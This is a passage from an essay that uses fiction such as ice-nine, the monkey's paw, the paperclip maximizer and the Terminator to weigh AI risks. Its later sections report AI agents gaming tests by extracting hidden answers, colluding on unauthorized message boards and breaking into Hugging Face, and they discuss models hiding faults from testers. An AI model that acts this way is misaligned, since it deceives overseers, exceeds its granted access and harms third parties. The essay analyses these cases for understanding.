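The institute used simplified settings and thought it unlikely that models would succeed under real conditions. The tests also measure what a model can do when told to, not what it would try on its own. A success rate of 60 percent on separate tasks doesn't mean that a model would copy itself 60 percent of the time. If it had to complete four steps in a row and had an independent 60 percent chance at each, it would finish all four about 13 percent of the time. It could try again after failing, though. Models have also improved since 2025, so the older scores probably understate what current ones can do. We can learn little from the scores about how fast people would find and delete copies on the open internet, which matters just as much for R.

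The model above assumes that R stays constant. That is reasonable for ice-nine, since a crystal can't change how it spreads, but an AI system might learn from its failures. Suppose R starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.1 each week as the copies get better at hiding. The original 100 copies fall to 72, then increase to about 700 after ten weeks. An administrator who looked only at the early figures would conclude that the copies were dying out.

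Defenders learn too, and they have an advantage that doctors usually lack because living germs vary. Copies of a single model are identical at first, so a method that detects one may detect them all.

The comparison between AI and ice-nine fails because self-copying leads to catastrophe in the novel only when the raw material is everywhere and nothing removes the product, and neither condition currently holds for AI. But an AI system can still do harm, because unlike ice-nine it doesn't need to copy itself to do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to multiply, because OpenAI was already running hundreds of them.

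### AI as a source of recipes

Nielsen's own argument concerns knowledge. He imagines an oracle that knows everything about physics and technology, and asks whether it could provide an easy recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month build a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion.

Nielsen uses ice-nine to challenge the common assumption that destruction on a vast scale is impossible without an enormous amount of energy. The crystal needs no large energy source, since it only rearranges water that is already there. An imaginary crystal is a weak reply to a claim about physics, because physics may rule it out. But the principle is sound, because a real crystal, Form II of the drug ritonavir, also converted the drug without any outside supply of energy.

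Susskind makes a better objection, that such a crystal would have formed by chance long ago. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, answers that water molecules can take up far more arrangements than random motion could try in billions of years, while a designer who understood water could search the promising ones. He stresses that he doesn't think a dangerous form of water is likely. He argues that people usually find new weapons by understanding something, and that the absence of accidents is weak evidence of what a directed search would find.

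That is correct but incomplete. The oceans have stayed liquid throughout their long history, which is strong evidence against an ice-nine much like ordinary ice. A directed search can also protect people. For example, a computed warning about Form II could have protected Abbott's patients.

Nielsen also gives examples that don't depend on Vonnegut. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria began to release oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life around them and caused a mass extinction. He calls this "at least a little like Ice-9", though much slower. This event is better evidence than the novel that a small change in chemistry can transform a planet, but evolution had a whole planet of microbes and an immense amount of time to produce that change, neither of which a teenager with $10,000 would have.

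Nielsen's most interesting example is an invented planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain covered by a thin protective layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. Although Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, this planet is a better intuition pump than ice-nine because it relies on a real reaction and gives a real reason why nobody there would suspect it.

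#### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom made the general argument in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

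Bostrom asks readers to imagine a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but nobody could have known beforehand that a bomb would require that much money. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a kilotonne of explosive yield, a little over 4 trillion joules, would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The main difficulty in making a bomb is the fissile material. Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way of making a bomb that was so simple he didn't want to describe it, but it still required plutonium, which governments control.

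A short calculation explains why ease of manufacture matters so much. If N people are able to use a recipe for ruin, and each has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

This illustration assumes that each person able to cause a catastrophe has a one in 100 million chance (q) of doing so in any given year. If 1,000 specialists have the ability, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100,000. With 10 million people it is nearly 10 percent, and with a billion a catastrophe is practically certain. The risk grows as more people gain the ability, even if no one becomes more violent.

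The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Nielsen cites a historian's statement that police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could supply the competence that such groups have mostly lacked. But the cult's record also shows how hard it was for a large organization with chemists and money to kill large numbers of people with a known poison.

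#### Could an AI find one, and could a beginner use it?

In his notes on superintelligence, Nielsen lists four things that might protect us from AI-discovered recipes for ruin, though he has strong doubts about all four. There may be no such recipes. If there are, AI may be unable to develop them. If it can, its safeguards may keep people from learning them. And if the safeguards fail, there may be nobody both willing and able to carry one out.

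Ice-nine bears only on whether recipes for ruin exist. The evidence from physics is reassuring about ice-nine itself, but doesn't rule out other recipes. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) acknowledges that nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today, but expects that someone will eventually discover one if science continues under present institutions. He admits that this belief rests partly on intuition, and that intuitions differ between fields. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen matter do things that once looked impossible, while economists may have more experience of how scarcity and cost get in the way.

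Nielsen divides the obstacles to AI developing recipes into those of thought, resources and experiment. A sufficiently capable AI would most directly reduce the obstacles of thought. Experiments would still be necessary wherever the answer depends on accidents of history, as it does in the human body, because theory alone would not reveal which molecules evolution happened to use. Where scientists already have an accurate theory, calculation can replace more of the experiments. This would apply to a new form of ice, but not to most of the biological dangers people worry about.

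Researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners overcome the last obstacle, practical ability. In a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while others could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

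So the models of that time did not turn beginners into virologists, but the trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a combined estimate of its success on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Because the trial tested only novices using the models of that time, it didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, or how much newer models would help novices or experts.

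Developers had already become cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company claimed to have shown that beginners would succeed, so the trial doesn't contradict them. But once a developer can no longer rule out that its model would help, it has to rely on safeguards.

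*Cat's Cradle* is a poor guide to how hard it is to use a dangerous technology, because using ice-nine takes no skill. In the novel, the sea freezes when Monzano's corpse, which contains ice-nine, falls into it. Making a pathogen or a bomb requires materials, equipment and practice, and each of these gives other people a chance to notice or intervene.

The novel also has nobody working on defenses against ice-nine. Nielsen points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else exists. A germ that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and it matters whether a missile shield is built before or after the missiles. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. Ice-nine is dominant, but many real dangers may not be.

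The distinction affects what governments should do. Bostrom considers an extreme remedy that combines much stronger global governance with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears so officers can watch for preparations for mass destruction. Nielsen is reluctant to accept such a regime and asks whether people could design surveillance that also demonstrably protects liberty. If one overlooked chip of ice-nine could end the world, as in the novel, only perfect surveillance would be enough, and almost any intrusion might seem justified. Imperfect measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, can prevent many attempts when a danger requires several difficult steps, and they restrict freedom far less.

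An imaginary recipe does, however, have a legitimate use in this debate. Nielsen observes that the most convincing way to argue that a recipe for ruin exists would be to publish one. Ice-nine lets people discuss the possibility without giving anyone instructions.

### The inventor and his heirs

Unlike Felix Hoenikker, some inventors of modern AI worry about the consequences of their work. Fortune (2024) calls Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize that year for work on neural networks, both Prometheus and Cassandra, and quotes him as saying, "I can't see a path that guarantees safety." But an inventor's concern is not enough to prevent a catastrophe, because other people can still use the invention.

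Hoenikker's curiosity in the novel is a real motive, and it doesn't require malice or even ambition. Nielsen admits to feeling it himself. He says a scientist who wonders whether some recipe for ruin exists naturally wants to prove that it does, but he thinks scientists ought to resist that urge.

The division of ice-nine among Hoenikker's children is more relevant to AI. It leads to disaster because every piece is as dangerous as the whole, the pieces don't wear out, and nobody has authority over all the holders. Model weights largely share these features. A copy works as well as the original, doesn't decay, and may belong to someone the developer has never heard of.

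Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. These companies can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes a model "open-weight". Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 16,000 H100 chips, but anyone who wanted the model only had to download it. *The open weight paradox* reports more than 20 million downloads within a month of its release.

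The developer can't undo such a release. It can take the file off its website and change the licence, but copies on other people's disks will remain, and they run without contacting the developer. No one has a complete list of who holds them. Even a recall that removed 99.999 percent of 20 million copies would leave 200, and any one of them could be copied and distributed worldwide again. Abbott had similar trouble getting rid of Form II. *The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, a forum post, says that a capable open-weight model "cannot be revoked" once released.

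Publishing a model also gives other people control over its safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that users can permanently remove an open-weight model's built-in restrictions, that this has recently become much easier, and that the companies don't know how people are using the models. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Causing a pandemic would still require laboratory work, but a developer shouldn't count on a published model's refusals. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a sturdier protection, since the model then contains less of it.

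The weights are less dangerous than ice-nine in several ways. They do nothing until someone runs them, and *Beyond Release* (2025) stresses that making a model available doesn't give everyone the computing power or skill to use it. They also become outdated. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best closed models stay about six months ahead of the best open ones. It argues that if the companies learned to align their systems, this lead would limit the threat of an open model taking over.

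That argument works better for takeover than for misuse. In a contest between AI systems, it helps if the stronger ones are on our side. But a model that can give someone the help they need to make a dangerous virus doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. A six-month lead then delays public access to the dangerous ability by six months. Whether that is long enough depends on what people do with the time, such as improving vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

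In other respects, a model's weights are harder to control than ice-nine. A thief can copy them, so the owner may not notice the theft. Ice-nine also always does the same thing, whereas someone who has the weights can train the model further, connect it to other programs or use it to help build a successor.

Open weights also have legitimate uses, whereas ice-nine has almost none except hardening swampy ground. Researchers can study an open model directly, and small companies can build on it without a large company's permission. Nielsen grants that open models may spread power more fairly in the short term, although he thinks that in the long term they will put too much power in too many hands. Unlike a ban on ice-nine, a ban on open weights would take away real benefits now to prevent harms that are uncertain and depend on the model.

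*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers decide how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. This makes sense because a company can publish private weights later but can't make published weights private again. However, safety tests measure what people can get a model to do at the time, and anyone who has the published weights can spend as long as they like finding out what else it can do.

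## The Sorcerer's Apprentice, the monkey's paw and the paperclip maximizer

Ice-nine only freezes water and can't be given orders, but many much older stories are about servants that follow an order exactly, with ruinous results. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), used several of these stories in an argument about computers. Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom later made related arguments about AI, and tests of AI agents in 2026 give some idea of how sound those arguments are.

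### Three wishes

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a sorcerer goes out and leaves his apprentice to fetch water. The apprentice enchants a broom to carry it, but he doesn't know the spell to stop it. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves carry water. The room is flooding when the sorcerer comes back and ends the spell.

W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" is about a dried paw from India that grants three wishes to each of three owners. A couple wish for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where their son works tells them that their son has died in an accident and that the company will pay them £200. They wish him back, something knocks at the door, and they use the last wish to send it away.

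King Midas, in the Greek myth, asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His food turns to gold too, so he can't eat.

These requests go wrong for different reasons. The apprentice had no way to stop the broom, the couple didn't say what they were unwilling to lose, and Midas asked for something he didn't want. The monkey's paw is a doubtful example of a literal-minded servant, because money from a forgotten savings account would also have satisfied the literal wish for £200. It seems closer to a hostile servant, since the holy man who enchanted it wanted to show that defying fate is foolish. Anyone who uses the story to warn about machines has to explain why a machine without ill will would also fulfill a request in a harmful way.

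Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* groups the apprentice's broom with the golem of Prague and treats such stories as warnings against hubris. Goethe's sorcerer draws a narrower lesson, that only a master should call up powerful spirits. Wiener tried to explain how a machine would go wrong, which neither moral does.

### Wiener's machines

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener's evidence was checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat their programmers. He concluded that designers may not understand a learning machine's tactics until long after it has acted on them.

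Wiener argued that the apprentice might have drowned before finding the right spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. In the same way, people may have an off switch for a fast machine but not learn that they should use it until the machine has done the damage. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send no signals about their position, so the patient can't stand up.

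Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong goal. Generals might one day use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

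In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw" and wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected learning machines to be just as literal. A planner whose war game omits the hunger and disease that follow a nuclear war makes the same mistake as the father in the story, who wishes for £200 without specifying that it must not cost his son's life.

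The book also explains why most human wishes turn out better. People usually pursue a goal in stages, compare each result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. The danger grows when nobody can inspect the process until it is over. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle he could grab before it hit a tree. He supported failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, but pointed out that they offer little protection against a danger nobody has recognized.

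The checkers programs and the slowness of human reactions support Wiener's argument from speed, even without the story of the broom. His claim that machines follow instructions literally has less support. The only goal in a game is to win under the rules, so a game-playing program doesn't have to account for anything else. Wiener assumed that machines doing other work would be similar.

### Russell's King Midas problem

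Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the difficulty of giving a machine the right objective "the old King Midas problem". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, illustrates it with a household robot that is supposed to make a high-protein dinner, finds no meat in the house and cooks the cat.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explains how a system can cause harm without malice: "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system whose objective mentions only some of the variables involved will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

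One of Wiener's own examples illustrates this. He imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because nobody buys most of the bottles. Suppose the factory can sell up to 10,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each, and each bottle costs 4 cents to make. If it makes q bottles, its daily profit in dollars is:

0.10 × min(q, 10,000) − 0.04q

The profit is $120 at 2,000 bottles and $600 at 10,000. An owner who had never made more than 10,000 bottles would think production was an excellent measure of success. But a machine that maximizes production will run the factory at its limit. If that is 30,000 bottles a day, the factory loses $200 a day, and after 180 days the owner has 3.6 million unsold bottles and has lost $36,000. The machine can cause this loss without any hostility toward the owner, because its objective doesn't take unsold stock into account.

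Russell's "often" is an important qualifier, because an omitted variable is at risk only if changing it helps with the objective. The machine has no reason to repaint the factory doors, for example, because their colour doesn't affect production. This also gives a reason for the harm, which the monkey's paw story does not, since a machine without ill will might still take a harmful route if it was the easiest.

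AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes a longer excerpt, in which Russell raises a second problem. He expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. The paperclip maximizer is the best-known story about that problem.

### Who thought of the paperclips

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an artificial mind need not have human motives, and that its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". It would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later supposes that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and it starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

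Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list about a machine intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper. Bostrom must have written the paper before presenting it, so it isn't clear from the dates who had the idea first.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the paperclip maximizer. In Bostrom's version, the programmers design the wrong goal. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said he had a different failure in mind, in which people try to give an AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks random to them. In his version, the machine might value tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips, though nobody had mentioned paperclips to it.

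The difference affects what developers should do. More careful instructions might prevent the failure Bostrom describes, as they would have helped Midas, but they would not prevent the one Yudkowsky describes, because the system wouldn't have adopted the goal in the instructions. The common retelling, in which someone orders an AI to make paperclips, leaves out this second danger.

### Two claims inside the story

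The paperclip story depends on two claims, that a highly intelligent machine could care about nothing but paperclips and that such a machine would seize resources and resist anyone who tried to stop it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends each claim with an argument that would work equally well for a machine that counted grains of sand.

#### Almost any goal can go with high intelligence

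Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can serve any goal. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who is good at planning routes can plan one to a hospital or to a bank he intends to rob.

Bostrom finds support in the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about what people value without coming to value any of it. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume, though, because even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them. A philosopher may object that anyone who fully understood morality would act morally. Bostrom answers that a machine could be very good at planning and still lack whatever else that understanding requires.

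This argument is convincing, but it shows only that such a machine is possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal, but he thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand than one with human values. That is less obvious now, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them for a particular task.

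#### Almost any goal gives reasons to gather resources and resist being stopped

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent machines with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Suppose a machine values only paperclips and expects to make 1,000 a day for the next year. If someone switches it off today, the world will have 365,000 fewer paperclips. The machine therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if it doesn't value its own survival. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a machine that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them. More money, energy and computing power would also help it make paperclips. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi.

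A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Suppose it is 99 percent sure of the count and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check adds half a percentage point of certainty, and the tenth adds about a thousandth of a point. If checking has no downside under the machine's goal, it never has a reason to stop. If each check has a downside that outweighs a thousandth of a point of certainty, it stops before the tenth.

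Bostrom grants that a machine may decide expanding isn't worthwhile if it has no easy way to gather resources or has equally powerful rivals. The thesis also assumes an agent that has a goal about the future and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal. The argument is therefore strong for an unrivalled superintelligence of that kind, but weaker for the AI systems people use today.

### How a good score goes bad

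Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means meeting a goal as literally stated, or earning a high score, while defeating its purpose. A system can do this without being superintelligent or planning to take over the world.

Suppose a developer wants a program that handles customers' orders correctly and judges each version by how many of 100 tests it passes. These invented figures compare four versions:

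| Version | Tests passed, out of 100 | Real orders handled correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick draft | 40 | 38 |
| After a day's work | 70 | 66 |
| After a week's work | 90 | 85 |
| Contains only the answers to the tests | 100 | 0 |

For the first three versions, choosing the highest test score means choosing the best program, but once the fourth version is available, it means choosing the worst.

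A more capable system is more likely to find that fourth version. Suppose one in 1,000 of the programs an AI might try merely contains the answers. If the AI tries ten at random, it has about a 1 percent chance of finding one of these. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent. A score can therefore work well for years and then fail when someone applies it to a stronger system, even if the tests stay the same.

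### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

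METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it submitted work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

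Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating runs raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave an estimate of over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

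The highest of the three estimates for the same model is about 24 times the lowest. The lowest may be too low, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. The highest counts breaking the test as success. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it found may not hold elsewhere. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

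Unlike the broom, which did what the apprentice ordered, a model that uses a forbidden strategy disobeys its instructions to get a better score. The developer therefore can't solve the problem simply by adding the missing words to the request. Training may have rewarded high scores more reliably than it rewarded following the rules, but METR's tests weren't designed to find the cause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

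In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main one in the attack was an internal OpenAI model.

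Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. They expected an automated scorer to check whether they had succeeded in the intended way. METR judged that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face's systems mainly to find clues about how to fool this scorer, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

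The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they thought it would help them pass a test. This is some evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, since an ordinary goal gave them a reason to seek information and access that nobody had granted. It is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's extreme case, in which a machine pursues resources without limit.

The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They inferred motives largely from the reasoning that the agents under investigation wrote down as they worked, which may be incomplete. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

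### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Critics of these stories can point out that a language model, unlike the broom, interprets requests the way people usually mean them. Someone who asks it how to fill a tub doesn't need to add that a flood would be unwelcome. The example of the robot that cooks the cat is dated for the same reason, since it depends on a machine that doesn't understand what a pet means to its owner. Bostrom anticipated this possibility in 2003, when he suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out the real intention behind a request.

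But a system can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfill it, as the orthogonality thesis implies. METR found that the agents in the July attack recognized that it was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part.

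Understanding did make a difference in at least one case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes an agent that recognized the activity as malicious and refused to join. The test was also unusual, with impossible tasks and hundreds of other agents already cheating, so we can't infer from the 90 percent figure how models behave in everyday use. Still, the evidence from July shows that understanding what people want doesn't guarantee that a model will do it.

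### Systems that don't maximize anything

A paperclip maximizer ranks every possible action by the number of paperclips it would produce. Modern AI systems may not work like that. Developers use scores to adjust a model's behaviour during training, but the trained model doesn't necessarily aim for high scores. It may have many habits and inclinations that don't combine into a single goal.

The July incident partly supports this objection. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. Other agents had recruited them, sometimes by arguing that the recruits no longer had a chance of a passing score. An agent in that position had little to lose by helping, but if it cared only about its own score, it also had nothing to gain.

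However, a system can game a score without being a maximizer. It only needs a tendency to look for ways around the rules when succeeding within them is hard or impossible. The objection therefore weakens the prediction that an AI would turn the planet into one product, but not the prediction that it will cheat. Developers might also later build systems that pursue goals more single-mindedly, which would make Bostrom's argument more relevant.

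### Correcting the machine and trying again

The apprentice couldn't stop the broom, and the paw allowed only three wishes. Developers can usually test a model, find its faults and retrain it. Wiener thought this kind of feedback made human wishes safer. In June METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were obvious and OpenAI had found and reported them. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too.

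METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose a developer starts with 100 bad tendencies in a model, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are hidden. Each round of testing finds and removes 90 percent of the obvious ones but only 10 percent of the hidden ones:

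| | Obvious | Hidden | Found in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 82 |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.6 |

Faults found fall by 98 percent, while hidden faults fall by only 19 percent. The model has improved, but much less than the test results suggest. The example also assumes that retraining never turns an obvious fault into a hidden one. If it did, more hidden faults would remain.

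The attack in July weakened METR's reassurance. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, so there were warning signs about two months before the break-in. Developers still got another chance, because the damage was limited and the agents left a huge record of what they had done. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

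How much developers can learn from the incident depends on whether they find its cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably address its causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR says tests before a model's release can't replace it, because only someone with deep access to a company's internal systems could check whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has just become better at hiding it.

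## The Terminator and whether an invented case can be evidence

People who hear that AI might endanger humanity often reply, "Like in *The Terminator*?" In James Cameron's 1984 film and its first sequel, the United States hands its nuclear defences to a computer network named Skynet. Skynet becomes self-aware, and when its operators try to switch it off, it attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on America. The war kills three billion people. Machines then hunt the survivors and send a robot assassin back in time to kill the mother of a resistance leader.

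Some people cite *The Terminator* to support worries about AI, and others cite it to dismiss those worries. Both groups treat a screenwriter's choices as evidence about real machines.

### One film, two opposite conclusions

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some people started calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day". In *James Cameron tried to warn us*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) write that Skynet was pure speculation in its day but now "looks more like a forecast". They concede that nothing like Skynet exists yet, and repeat a legend that Cameron got the idea from a fever dream.

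The resemblance is fairly weak. Skynet starts a nuclear war to protect itself, whereas the agents in July seem to have been looking for clues about how to fool a scorer. Even a closer match would be weak evidence, because film-makers have imagined many futures and people remember the ones that seem to have come true.

A day after "Skynet Day", Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported fiction being used to dismiss fears about AI. Jensen Huang, whose company makes chips for AI, told policymakers that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that such stories were "science fiction". He also argued that frightening people away from AI would do more harm than the technology. That is a real argument about harm, and its strength does not depend on science fiction.

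Both uses can appear in one column. The title of the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) tells readers to relax, but the columnist, Steven Greenhut, also writes that a report by a British research group reads like the scene just before Skynet wakes up. The group counted 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system. In one, a system inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent. Comparing the incidents to the film doesn't show how serious most of them were or how the group found them.

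The agents' transcripts from July would be the same if Cameron had never had his fever dream, and so would every good reason to doubt that AI will wipe anyone out.

### Yudkowsky's argument

According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. His 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, is a reply to people who say they know the film isn't true and only want to use it as a starting point for discussion.

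Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing storytellers from forecasters. Storytellers have to entertain, and he quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out and nothing replaces it. Bostrom thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

A careful viewer could try to correct for this by mentally removing the heroes. Yudkowsky thinks the correction isn't enough, because a story has to follow a single path. He makes the point with a parody in which a man boards an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent. A forecaster ought to think in probabilities like these, but no one could enjoy a whole novel written that way. The author can't write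 "I don't know" and leave the plot open, even when the characters don't know what will happen.

Details also make a story less likely to come true, even as they make it more vivid. If a plot makes 20 independent claims about the future, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. A short name for the whole story, such as "Skynet", makes it easy to forget how many separate claims the story contains.

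Yudkowsky next objects to taking the question itself from fiction. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Someone who asks whether AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked out one possibility among many. Yudkowsky treats it as needing 100 bits to specify, which makes it one among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, four possibilities would remain, and if they were equally likely, the capsules would have a 25 percent chance. Five more bits in their favour would raise that to 91 percent. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility worth asking about, and a person who takes the question from a film has skipped that step.

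National Geographic, for example, asks whether today's chatbots are a stepping stone toward Data from *Star Trek*, C-3PO from *Star Wars* or, more ominously, the Terminator. All three are single machines with bodies and personalities. A reader who considers only these three won't think of a thousand copies of one program exchanging messages on a hidden board, which is closer to what happened in July.

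Yudkowsky argues that people remember films as if the events had happened somewhere. Viewers of the Terminator films didn't hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. But when he raised the subject of very capable AI, people treated the film as a precedent, asking whether such AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* in the tone they might use to mention a war in medieval Italy.

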